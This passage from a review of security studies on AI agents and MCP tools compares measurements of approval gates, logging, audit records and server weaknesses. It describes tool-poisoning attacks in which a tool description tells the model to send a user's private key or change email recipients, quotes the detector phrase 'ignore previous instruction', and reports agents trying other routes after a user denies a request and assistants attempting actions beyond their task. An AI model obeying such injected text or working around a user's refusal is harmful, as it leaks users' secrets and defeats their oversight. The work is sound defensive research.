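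The presence of tests is also a poor guide to how many faults they would catch. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, ran the existing tests of ten large agents, each with at least 10,000 stars. They focused on the code that handles the model's output, because that is where requests become actions. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in that code. The researchers then used mutation testing, which involves planting small faults in the code to see whether any test fails. The tests caught 34% of these faults.

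The results varied widely between projects. The tests of Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran 93% of those lines and caught 71% of the faults. For RD-Agent, Microsoft's research agent, the figures were 5% and 4%. The tests of OpenHands, a coding agent, caught 42% of the faults and those of Browser Use caught 25%, although Dai and colleagues use both projects as examples of good testing. Since Xiong and colleagues only accepted projects whose tests they could run, an average over all agents would presumably be lower.

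They also classified 700 of the decision points in this code. Thirty were policy guards, which decide whether to permit something the model has requested. Existing tests exercised every outcome, such as both "allow" and "refuse", for 15 of the 30. That 50% was the highest share for any type of decision, compared with 26% across all 700. The researchers suggest that guards are easy to test because a developer can substitute a fake policy that returns whichever answer the test needs. But such a test checks only that the application follows the policy, so it would pass even if the real policy wrongly allowed the theft of the password folder.

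### How reliable the labels are

Dai and colleagues disclose most of the study's limits. They recorded only whether a mechanism was present, not whether it worked, and they did not calculate how often two reviewers would independently give the same label. They explain that the categories were still changing while they worked and that they settled doubtful cases by discussion. That is normal when researchers are developing categories, but it is a weakness once they use the finished categories to produce rates. They could have had two people relabel a few dozen projects with the final rules.

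Hasan and colleagues' experience suggests that this would have been worth doing. Their two raters agreed well on which testing techniques a function used, but their first attempt at classifying what part of the software it tested gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.87 after a third researcher resolved the conflicts. Deciding whether a project "has permission controls" takes at least as much judgement as deciding what a single test is for.

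Language models also helped by summarising the repositories and finding possible evidence, which people then checked. This check reduces false positives but does less to catch safeguards that the search missed, and a missed sandbox, for example, is counted as absent. The study found secret management in 63.9% of projects, and some of the remaining 36.1% may have it too. Missed evidence is less likely to explain the scarcity of attack tests, because the search would have had to miss them in more than 70 projects for half of the sample to have them.

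The choice of projects, by contrast, probably makes safeguards look more common than they are in open-source agents generally. Popular repositories have more contributors and more outside scrutiny than the average one, and coding agents have an obvious need for sandboxes and approval prompts. Popularity may have less effect on the kind of testing a project does. When Hasan and colleagues compared the ten most popular frameworks with the rest, they found a reliable difference in only one technique, checking that the code made the expected calls to a stand-in component.

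### The missing count of injection defences

Many of the safeguards above defend against injection in a broad sense, but they do not act on the text itself. Dai and colleagues sorted safeguards into six families, none of which covers filters that screen incoming text or markers that separate untrusted text from instructions. The fixed header and ordering rules in oh-my-claudecode are roughly this kind of measure, but they appear in the study only as something the project tests.

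No study published by early December 2026 appears to provide a usable rate for these measures. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) comes closest, with a comparison of six open-source agents. The coding agents among them limited actions more than they sanitized inputs, partly because they usually work in folders that the user trusts. They did not check workspaces or web pages for hostile instructions before the model read them, and their monitoring was partial. This plausibly describes how leading agents work, but six hand-picked cases cannot be used to estimate how common these measures are.

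Counting the projects that import a guardrail library could mislead, because a project may import one and call none of its checks, or only irrelevant ones. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) looked at one such library, Guardrails AI, which offers ready-made checks for a model's inputs and outputs. The paper concerns attacks in which a model passes hostile text to another part of a web application, such as its database. The library has checks for prompt injection in general, but most of its checks did not directly apply to these attacks. The one clear exception was a check for database queries.

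A better count would require people to read the code of a random sample. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this for a different safeguard, limits that stop a hostile tool from running up the user's bill by returning huge amounts of text. They searched 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related connection code for keywords and reviewed every match. Two of them then read 95 randomly chosen repositories in full and found a working limit of some kind in 17 (17.9%). Because the 95 were a random sample, one can calculate a margin of error for that rate, roughly 11% to 27%, which is not possible for the 157 popular projects. The same method would work for filters and text markers if researchers read host applications, where untrusted text enters the model's input, as well as servers.

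## Approval, allow lists and logging in 1,723 applications that use MCP

Majeed and colleagues studied host applications, not the MCP servers they call, because approval gates and allow lists belong in the host. They used language models to find 1,723 hosts on GitHub and to label the controls in each one. Of these hosts, 90.8% have some kind of logging and 77.2% have an allow list, but only 37.2% have an approval gate.

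### From 46 searches to 1,723 hosts

GitHub has no category for MCP hosts, so the researchers wrote 46 search queries. Seventeen searched for phrases such as "MCP Client" in a project's name, description, topics or README. The other 29 searched code for library components that hosts typically use. The queries, last run in June 2026, returned 21,355 repositories. Merging duplicates and dropping projects with fewer than 10 stars or less than 10 kilobytes of content left 6,994 candidates. Dai and colleagues set a higher threshold of 100 stars for the 157 projects in their study.

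Most candidates were not hosts, because the same library components also appear in servers and in the libraries themselves. Two researchers read a random sample of 68 candidates and found 21 hosts. For the full set, they gave GPT-5 each project's README and the files with the most MCP-related terms, and asked it to assign one of five types or answer "Unsure". It labelled 1,727 projects as hosts and 2,732 as servers. The rest were mostly libraries, documentation and unrelated software.

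Of the 68 projects that people had labelled, 21 were hosts. The model identified 19 of them and did not misclassify any other project as a host. If it missed hosts at the same rate throughout, the final collection lacks about 180. The researchers also checked 30 of the 1,727 projects and found one mistake, a documentation project with a small demonstration program. They removed it and three projects that had since gone offline, which left 1,723.

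### What counted as a control

| Control | What the code had to show | Hosts that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Log messages, on by default, about MCP connections, tool calls or errors | 1,557 of 1,714 (90.8%) |
| Allow list | A check while the program runs that can reject or skip a server or tool because of a setting the user controls | 1,325 of 1,717 (77.2%) |
| Approval gate | A step that blocks the tool call until the user answers | 638 of 1,714 (37.2%) |

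The totals differ because the researchers left out hosts whose code did not settle the question.

The allow-list rule is fairly easy to meet. AstrBot, an open-source chatbot platform, meets it with an on/off switch for each server. In the email assistant example, such a switch could disable the whole mailbox server, but it could not block sending while still allowing the assistant to read mail. The rule does exclude hosts where users can remove a server only by deleting it from a configuration file, so some of the 22.8% without an allow list still offer a crude way to limit the agent.

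The gate rule requires a blocking step but, unlike the logging rule, does not require the feature to be on by default. The 37.2% may therefore include hosts that start with the gate switched off.

For 1,703 hosts, the researchers had a label for every control and could count the combinations.

| Controls in the host | Share |
|---|---|
| Logging and an allow list, but no gate | 40.0% |
| All three | 32.3% |
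| Logging only | 16.4% |
| None of the three | 3.5% |
| Other combinations | About 8% |

Of the hosts, 20.0% have neither an allow list nor a gate. Once a user connects a server to one of these hosts, the model can run any tool the server offers just by requesting it. The figures also imply that more than nine in ten hosts with a gate also have an allow list, compared with about two-thirds of hosts without a gate. Developers evidently use gates in addition to allow lists and seldom as a substitute for them.

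NextChat logs a tool call and runs it, while ChatMCP waits for the user's approval first. The difference in code can be small, since ChatMCP's approval step takes only a few lines in the part of the program that handles the model's requests. ChatMCP also logs its MCP activity and has switches for each server and each tool, so it has all three controls.

The significance of a missing gate depends on the type of host. Majeed and colleagues classify 68.7% of their sample as AI assistants, 21.6% as support tools for building, testing or debugging AI systems, and 9.7% as infrastructure that manages or relays MCP servers. A developer who presses a button in a testing tool to see what a server returns has already decided to make the call, and a relay may have no user to ask. The paper does not report gate rates by group, but even if all 638 applications with gates were assistants, only about 54%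 of assistants would have one.

### Why a log message is not an audit trail

The 90.8% figure includes any host that writes ordinary log messages about connections or errors, even one that only records each server it connects to at start-up. It is therefore a poor measure of how many hosts keep an audit trail, which would let someone reconstruct what the agent did, in order, after something went wrong.

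NextChat's message identifies the server connection but not the tool or its inputs. If the hostile email made NextChat copy the password folder, the message would show only that a request had gone to the command-line server. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) outlines a much fuller entry for a single tool call, which would record the session, the plan the agent was following, the call, the credential that permitted it and the version of the policy that allowed it. From that entry, the owner could see which command ran and that it ran while the agent was supposed to be summarising mail.

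Other research is little help in estimating how many agents keep a record like that. The safeguard tables for the 157 popular projects have no logging category. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes an earlier study of 110 open-source machine-learning applications, in which the code for training models had the most logging statements and the code for deploying them had the fewest. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists about ten open-source programs that trace or replay an agent's run, but the list doesn't show how many developers use them.

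*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of the records themselves. It examines whether an outsider could check an agent framework's record of a run without trusting the program that wrote it. None of the 16 open-source frameworks studied allowed this. Nearly all were for coding, and they included Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. Fourteen either kept no durable record of a session or rewrote or deleted the record in normal use. The frameworks came from earlier surveys of agent designs, so the results do not give a rate for agents in general, but the sample includes some of the most widely used projects.

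The records of SWE-agent, a research program that repairs software, had gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the program rejected them, prompted the model again, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The missing calls never ran, so the gaps hid only what the model had tried to do. Each record looked complete, and Dai, Yang and colleagues noticed the gaps only because their test environment kept its own copy of the traffic between the program and the model.

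The researchers also tested whether protecting a log against tampering would help. They added a chain of checksums to the log of aider, another coding agent, and then made aider omit or invent messages as it ran. The log passed verification in all 28 runs because the checksums detect only changes made after aider writes it. Comparing a program's record with a second one kept outside the program worked much better. In the strictest test, this exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

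Ordinary records are still useful. In the same research, language models that read a run's record named the software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% for models that saw only the finished code. However, *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for observing coding agents, reports that the agents' session logs may contain secrets. A log of every tool input in the email example could store the mailbox's access key, so fuller logging requires more redaction.

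Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, read 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Monitoring or traces were clearly visible in 37, but only six made clear where a person or policy could halt an action. This is weaker evidence than code, because a paper may leave out a checkpoint that the software has. They argue that a record shifts the work of checking to the user, at a point when it may be too late to intervene. That argument applies to the 56.4% of hosts in the two most common ungated combinations, which keep logs but have no gate.

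### Do approval prompts protect users?

The model chooses an agent's tool calls while the program is running, so nobody can inspect them in advance. Majeed and colleagues therefore regard the call itself as the only place to intervene. If a hostile email, a compromised server or the model's own mistake produces a harmful request, a host without an approval step gives the user no chance to refuse it. The stakes are also rising, because tools that change something outside the agent went from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026, according to an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published MCP tools that Majeed and colleagues cite.

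The advice to ask for confirmation has been in the specification since at least the March 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so developers also had more than a year's notice before the researchers collected their sample.

Some experimental evidence suggests that approval prompts help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Without an approval step, all seven unrequested actions would have gone ahead. The one participants allowed most often was a call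 to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they stopped about 68% of unrequested actions.

A second group, which used a model that approved some actions and passed the rest to the user, stopped 53.9%. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and stopped only about 40%. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so lax rules don't explain the low figure. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some late recruits directly to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomised. The rules also covered kinds of action, whereas most allow lists cover servers or tools. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that settings made in advance can replace a decision at the time.

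The usual objection to approval prompts is that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence for this. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, though this alone proves little because most commands are probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

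These figures support the objection, but tiredness explains only part of them. More than 80% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They were working in a test environment and may have been less careful than they would be with their own files at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would replace the prompts with an automated check by default. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

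The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the number of prompts. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, such as the purchase of a $25 lounge pass, while Anthropic's testers read commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval but only 3% of single permission requests. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly, but both sets of figures suggest that people do refuse when they can see what they are agreeing to.

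Reports of real damage support arguments both for and against relying on approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or were vulnerable to such misuse. Problems with user review were a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, so a working approval prompt might have prevented some of the harm. But users had often switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains. Public reports cannot show how often approval prompts work, because few people report a deletion they refused.

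Developers have tried several ways to ask users for approval less often. Some programs let the user permanently approve a type of command, and others run commands in a sandbox without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that permanent approval widens what the agent can do unnoticed, and that sandboxing depends on the sandbox being configured correctly. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

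*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends sorting actions by risk, so that harmless ones proceed, risky ones need approval and a few are never allowed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that agents look for another way to complete a task after a user denies a request. Someone who stops the email assistant from opening the password folder may have meant to forbid every action that needs those passwords, but the approval prompt has no option for that.

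This evidence suggests that requiring approval for a few consequential actions, and describing each one clearly, protects users better than requiring it for every action or for none. The 37.2% figure doesn't show how many hosts do this, because it includes any blocking prompt, however often it appears and however little it explains. The rule also requires a person's answer, so a host that relied entirely on automated checks would count as having no approval gate. As more developers adopt such checks, the measured rate could fall even as users become safer.

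### How reliable the model's labels are

People labelled only a small part of the data behind these rates. The researchers read 50 randomly chosen hosts to develop their categories, and two researchers independently labelled 29 of those hosts. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, which measures agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. The score pools five questions: how the host stores its server list, whether it uses an official MCP library, and whether it has each of the three controls.

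Pooling makes the agreement look better than it was on the hardest question. On individual questions, the two researchers gave the same label 75.9% to 93.1% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, 75.9% agreement means an alpha of at most about 0.53. The pooled score can be higher because it also compares labels that nobody would confuse, such as "file" and "yes", which answer different questions. The researchers had a reason to pool, since alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly every answer is the same, as with logging. But they do not report which question had 75.9% agreement, so it may have been the one about gates.

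A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then labelled the full collection. Its answers matched the human labels 98.3% of the time on the 50 hosts, but that test was too easy because the researchers had used the same hosts to write the categories and choose the search terms. In a later check of 30 randomly sampled hosts, agreement was 96.5%, ranging from 93.1% to 100% across the questions. The small drop is reassuring, but 30 hosts are too few to measure accuracy precisely. A score of 93.1% on about 29 hosts is consistent with a true accuracy between 78% and 98%.

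Testing on fresh items can make a bigger difference than it did here. Yan had a model label what MCP tools do, refined its instructions using 20 tools, and then tested the final instructions on 100 others. The model's labels exactly matched the human labels for 69% of the 100 fresh tools, while Yan's figures imply about 90% for the 20 used in tuning. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the task was harder than deciding whether a host writes log messages.

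Both of Majeed and colleagues' accuracy figures exclude cases where the model answered "Unsure", which it did on at least one question for 529 hosts, nearly a third of the collection. The researchers resolved 471 of these, a strength of the study, but do not report how consistently people judged these harder cases.

The method is also more likely to miss a gate than to report one that doesn't exist. For each host, the model received at most 20 files, cut to 20,000 characters each, and files that mention MCP came first. A general-purpose approval dialog that covers every tool might be in a file that never mentions MCP, and so might not reach the model. In a trial on ten hosts, cutting the limit from 20 files to 10 caused the model to miss evidence. The model was also told to answer "yes" only if the files clearly showed a blocking step. The paper gives no separate precision and recall for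 gates, so readers cannot correct the rate for these errors.

Dai, Yang and colleagues used stricter checks for the 16 frameworks. They had a model judge each property three times and quote a file and line for every verdict, and a program confirmed that the files existed. Another model searched for evidence behind every "absent" verdict, and a model from a second company repeated the whole process. Two people then judged 33 of the same cases without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on 26, or 78.8%. This was below the 80% minimum the researchers had set in advance, so they drew no conclusions from the properties in that sample.

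Repeating all of this for 1,723 hosts would take a lot of work, but people could label a few hundred without seeing the model's labels, including plenty that the model had marked as having no gate. Until someone does this, the uncertainty can only be estimated roughly. If the model's accuracy on gates were 93.1%, the true rate would be about 30% if every error was a wrongly reported gate, or about 44% if every error was a missed one. If accuracy were 78%, the low end of the margin of error, missed gates alone could raise the rate to 59%. Gates would still be much rarer than logging in all these cases. Most hosts probably lack a gate, but that finding is less certain.

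## A code scan of the official registry of MCP servers

Majeed and colleagues examined the applications that call MCP servers, but a flaw in a server can expose a user's files or accounts even if the application asks permission before every call. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the code of 14,353 servers in the official MCP registry for eight kinds of weakness. The scan flagged a serious weakness in 11.14% of them, or about 7.6% after a correction for false alarms. The paper does not correct for weaknesses the scan missed, and that correction could be larger than the one for false alarms.

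### From registry entries to code

In August 2026 the registry listed 21,643 servers, which had published 72,606 versions in the previous eleven months. Kraishan downloaded all the entries and looked for each server's code on GitHub. The entries of 4,453 servers gave no usable GitHub address, and another 2,548 pointed to repositories that no longer existed. A few hundred more failed for other reasons, which left 14,353 servers, about two-thirds of the registry. Kraishan excluded the other third from the calculations instead of counting it as safe. Some of those servers are presumably closed-source services, which may be better or worse protected than the rest.

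The official registry covers only part of what developers have published. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) counted 148,919 GitHub repositories related to MCP in June 2026. Of these, 33,319 passed a light test of activity and popularity, though not all of them are servers.

Kraishan's program took up to 40 files from each repository, starting with those that launch the server or handle tool calls, and skipped tests and demonstrations. It then searched 248,817 files for 31 text patterns, one of which matches a setting that turns authentication off.

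| Weakness | What the patterns looked for | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | Settings that open the server to the network, turn off authentication or accept requests from any website | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | Outside code installed without a fixed version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated fetch | Requests to web addresses the server has not checked | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
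| Command injection | Tool inputs that might run as commands or code | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Ambient authority | Broader access than the tool needs | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Insecure secrets | Passwords or access keys handled unsafely | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | A caller's access token sent on to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | Hidden instructions in a tool's description | 0% | not measured | none |

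Kraishan rates exposure, command injection, token passthrough and tool poisoning as high-severity.

The scan flagged nothing in 84.8% of the servers, but this does not show that their developers adopted any safety practice. A local calculator server that uses stdio is not open to the network, so it avoids the most common weakness even if its developer never thought about authentication. The scan's patterns did not cover logging, sandboxes or defences against injected text, so a server without any of these can still have no flags.

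### Correcting for false alarms

To measure the scanner's precision, Kraishan sampled 42 findings from each of the seven classes that had any and judged by hand whether each was a real problem. The corrected rate is the share of flagged servers multiplied by the precision.

For unauthenticated exposure, 30 of the 42 findings were real, a precision of 71.4%. The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers, so the corrected estimate is 6.83% (9.57% × 0.714), or about 980 servers. For command injection, 7 of the 42 were real, which lowers the estimate from 1.06% to 0.18%, or about 25 servers. With margins of error, the estimates range from 5.4% to 7.9% for exposure and from 0.09% to 0.32% for command injection.

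The precision differs because a text pattern can detect a line that switches off authentication but cannot tell whether a tool's input can run as a command. That requires following the input through the program to see whether anything checks it on the way.

Even a correct exposure finding doesn't prove that a stranger can reach the server, because its operator may run it behind a gateway that checks logins or on a private network. Kraishan did not contact any running servers, which would be the only way to find out.

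Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of servers have a serious weakness. This is the sum of the corrected rates for the high-severity classes. Adding the rates works because few servers had more than one class of finding.

Two choices make the corrected rates somewhat low. Kraishan counted doubtful cases as false alarms, and the correction applies the precision of a single finding to a whole server. The 4,719 findings cover 2,465 combinations of server and class, almost two each, so a server whose sampled finding was a false alarm may still have a real problem of the same kind. Kraishan was the only labeller, so there is no measure of how often a second expert would have disagreed.

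### How many problems the scan missed

Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had flagged nothing and found a real problem in two of them. Kraishan calls this 1.7% miss rate small and treats the corrected rates as only slightly too low.

That conclusion leaves out the number of unflagged files. The scanner flagged nothing in roughly 245,000 files. If 1.7% of those contain a missed problem, that is about 4,000 files, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings. The 1.7% is also imprecise because it is based on only two cases. Its margin of error runs from 0.5% to 5.9%, or about 1,100 to 14,000 files.

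Many of the 4,719 findings are false alarms, so counting them all overstates the share of real problems the scanner caught. If each class contributed findings in proportion to the servers flagged for it, about 3,200 findings would be real. With 4,000 more missed, the scanner would have caught about 44% of the real problems. Given the margin of error, that share could be from 18% to 74%.

The paper instead reports a recall of 94% to 100% within the labelled sample. The 94% appears to come from token passthrough, where 33 findings were confirmed and the scanner missed two (33 of 35). The scanner flagged this class on only 98 servers, and the 33 came from a check of 42 of those findings. The two misses came from reading about one in 2,000 of the unflagged files, so combining the two counts in one fraction makes misses look far rarer than they probably are.

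Both misses were cases of token passthrough, in which a server takes an access token from the caller and uses it with another service. That service then records the server's actions as the token owner's. The corrected rate for this weakness is 0.54%. If 4,000 files contained missed cases and each belonged to a different server, the true rate would be about 28%. It would be much lower if the files were concentrated in a few servers, and the sample cannot show which case is closer to the truth. The sample also does not rule out many misses in the other classes, since finding none in 120 files is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%.

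All these estimates assume that the 120 files are representative, but the paper does not state how Kraishan chose them. The figure of 4,000 would be too high if the files came mainly from code that handles tool calls, where problems are more likely, and too low if they included unusually many simple configuration files. It is a poor estimate of the missed problems, but it shows that 120 files cannot support the claim that few problems were missed.

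### Changes after publication

A server that was safe when a user installed it may later become unsafe. Kraishan compared the descriptions, software packages and web addresses in successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. At least one of these changed in 51.1% of the servers. In 40.6%, there was a "silent" change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same.

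Most silent changes were probably harmless. About nine in ten servers with a silent change had edited their registry description, which is limited to 100 characters, and correcting a spelling mistake would count as a change.

The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved their web address to a different host are more worrying. Suppose the email assistant relies on a remote mailbox server and takes its address from the registry. If the address changes to a machine that a stranger controls, the assistant will send its next request, and any credentials with it, to the stranger. Kraishan does not claim that any of the 370 moves were malicious, and most were surely routine changes of hosting, but neither the registry nor the application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

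*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes one way a takeover could happen. When a developer deletes or renames a GitHub account, the old name can become available to anyone. An attacker who registers it can recreate the repository that a registry still links to. In mid-2025, Li and Gao found 516 listings open to this attack in four unofficial registries.

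The figures of 40.6% for silent changes and 4.2% for moved addresses apply only to servers with several versions, which make up 41% of the official registry. Across all 21,643 servers, the shares are about 17% and 1.7%. These are closer to the results of *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), which reconstructed 120 snapshots of the same registry covering 89 days to July 2026. It found that three-quarters of the entries never changed, and that the 5% of servers with the most changes accounted for 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, about 12% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description.

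Both studies miss changes to the descriptions of a server's tools, which would matter most to an agent because the model reads them when choosing what to call. The registry does not store these descriptions, so a developer can rewrite them without changing the registry entry.

Servers with a silent change had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both are signs of less mature development. Age may also explain part of this, since older servers have had more time to change and also have more findings. The comparison does not adjust for age or the amount of code.

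### Are popular servers safer?

Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings (0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Kraishan also divided the servers into tenths by stars. The top tenth had the lowest rate of high-severity findings (7.5%), and the second tenth from the bottom had the highest (18.6%).

The peak in the second tenth must come from how the analysis ordered servers with equal numbers of stars, not from their popularity. Almost half of the servers have no stars, so every server in the second tenth has zero, as does every server in the tenths on either side. This rules out the paper's suggestion that servers in the second tenth are visible enough to attract users but not enough to attract scrutiny.

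A second analysis held the amount of code, the age of the repository and a few other features constant, and found that the odds of a high-severity finding were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. The overall correlation is close to zero partly because popular servers tend to have more code, which gives the scan's patterns more chances to match.

Stars are therefore a poor guide for choosing a server, even though popular projects may take more care per line of code. Recent maintenance and having a licence did not help predict findings either. An outdated connection method was a better warning sign. Of the 308 servers that still declared a transport MCP has deprecated, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement.

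### What the other code scans counted

The best-known earlier figure comes from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported a vulnerability in 7.2% of the servers it scanned (42 of 583). The study collected 1,899 servers in March 2025 but scanned only those with at least ten stars.

This rate is close to Kraishan's corrected 7.6%, but the two scans mostly detected different problems. Exposed passwords and access keys affected 3.6% of the servers that Hasan and colleagues scanned, compared with a corrected 0.26% for insecure secrets in Kraishan's scan of the registry. Missing access control affected only 1.4% of the servers in Hasan's sample, while unauthenticated exposure makes up most of Kraishan's total. The earlier study used SonarQube, a general-purpose code checker with its own rules, and did not measure how many of its findings were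 real.

While setting up servers for a second scanner, mcp-scan, Hasan and colleagues noticed problems that it did not flag. One server needed access to the user's entire disk to read Apple Notes. Another, for the game engine Godot, automatically approved sensitive operations by default. The researchers found these failures of permission scoping and approval only because they installed the servers by hand.

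Li and Gao started from the largest collection, 67,057 entries in six registries, but extracted tools from only about 31,000 of them, in four registries. They flagged 833 as vulnerable, or about 2.7%. Some servers appear in more than one registry, so the 31,000 entries include duplicates.

They checked 41 of the flagged servers and confirmed that 37 were vulnerable, a precision of 90%. This is far higher than the 17% for command injection in Kraishan's scan, probably because their program also checked whether the suspicious code was inside a tool that a model could call. They did not measure how many vulnerable servers the program missed.

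*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gathered 17,630 entries from six marketplaces and kept 8,401 as valid projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients). More than half of the entries were of little value, including placeholders, inactive copies and projects without runnable code. Counting such entries lowers the measured rates of both vulnerabilities and safeguards, because an empty repository has neither.

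The paper's maintenance figures are harder to believe. It reports that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year, but it appeared in September 2025, ten months after Anthropic released MCP. Those projects would have been abandoned before the protocol existed. Either the dates are wrong or the filter admitted projects that were not MCP servers.

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro used language models instead of fixed patterns. They had a model search about 19,000 MCP repositories for vulnerabilities. It reported 17,558, and a second pass to remove obvious errors left just over 15,000. They drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to a different model, which kept 438. They reviewed the 438 by hand and confirmed 93, or 4.1% of the 2,287 sampled.

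The researchers' estimate of about 770 vulnerable repositories is mistaken, because they multiplied the 4.1% by 19,000 repositories when the 4.1% is a share of reported vulnerabilities. Multiplying it by the 15,000 reports gives about 610 real vulnerabilities, which would be in fewer than 610 repositories because some have more than one. This total leaves out any real vulnerabilities the second model rejected. The researchers also chose not to count missing authentication, because most MCP servers lack authentication. Missing authentication makes up most of what Kraishan counted as serious.

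| Study | Collected | Examined for vulnerabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 servers | 583 with at least ten stars | 7.2% flagged |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 entries | About 31,000 with extractable tools | 2.7% flagged, nine in ten of those checked were real |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | All by model, 438 reports by hand | 93 confirmed from 2,287 sampled reports |
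| Kraishan | 21,643 servers | 14,353 with code | 11.14% with a high-severity finding, about 7.6% corrected |

### Why tool poisoning can be 5.5% or zero

Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool's description. Suppose the email assistant's user also installs a stranger's arithmetic server. Its `add` tool takes two numbers and an extra input called `sidenote`. The tool's description includes an instruction to read the user's private login key and put it in `sidenote`, with a claim that the tool will not work otherwise. When the user asks for a sum, the model first requests the key file and then passes its contents to `add`, which sends the key to the server's owner.

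Li and Gao, who give this example, tried attacks of this kind on four host applications. Among the models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4 misused the host's own tools in all five runs on every host, and GPT-4o did so in 20% to 80% of runs, depending on the host. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. A poisoned tool may also work without being run. In another test, one tool's description included an instruction to change the recipient whenever the model sent email with a different server's tool, and this usually worked on three of the four hosts.

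The three estimates of how common poisoning is differ enormously:

- Hasan and colleagues ran mcp-scan successfully on 73 randomly chosen servers and reported potential poisoning in 5.5%, which is four servers.
- Li and Gao searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" and for attention-grabbing labels, and found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions among about 31,000 entries, or 0.06%.
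- Kraishan found none.

The small sample explains only part of the gap. Mcp-scan flagged four of 73 servers, so the true share it would flag could be from about 2% to 13%, which is still far above the other two rates.

A more likely explanation is that the detectors counted different things. Tool descriptions normally contain instructions that tell the model when and how to use each tool. Li and Gao read their 18 cases and found that most were demonstrations of the attack, published for teaching or research. Five only told the model to use another tool. One of these five, an email server, included an instruction, labelled as important, about using a second tool to remove messages from the inbox. A loose detector could count that as poisoning when a strict one would not. Hasan and colleagues describe their four cases only as potential poisoning and do not report whether any was a real attack.

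Kraishan's finding of zero poisoning is also less certain than it looks. The paper reports poisoning in none of 14,353 servers, with an upper limit of 0.03%. But the patterns for poisoning were applied only to tool descriptions, and the program recovered tool definitions from just 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. With 4,238 as the denominator, the upper limit is about 0.09%, and this covers only wording that the patterns could recognise. Kraishan could not measure the precision of these patterns because there were no findings to check, and the paper reports no test of them on descriptions known to be poisoned.

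The server populations also differ. Hasan and colleagues sampled servers with at least ten stars in early 2025, some of them from Anthropic's list, while Kraishan scanned the official registry in August 2026. Running both detectors on the same servers, with some known poisoned descriptions added, would show how much of the gap comes from the servers and how much from the detectors.

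## Authentication on MCP servers that are live on the internet

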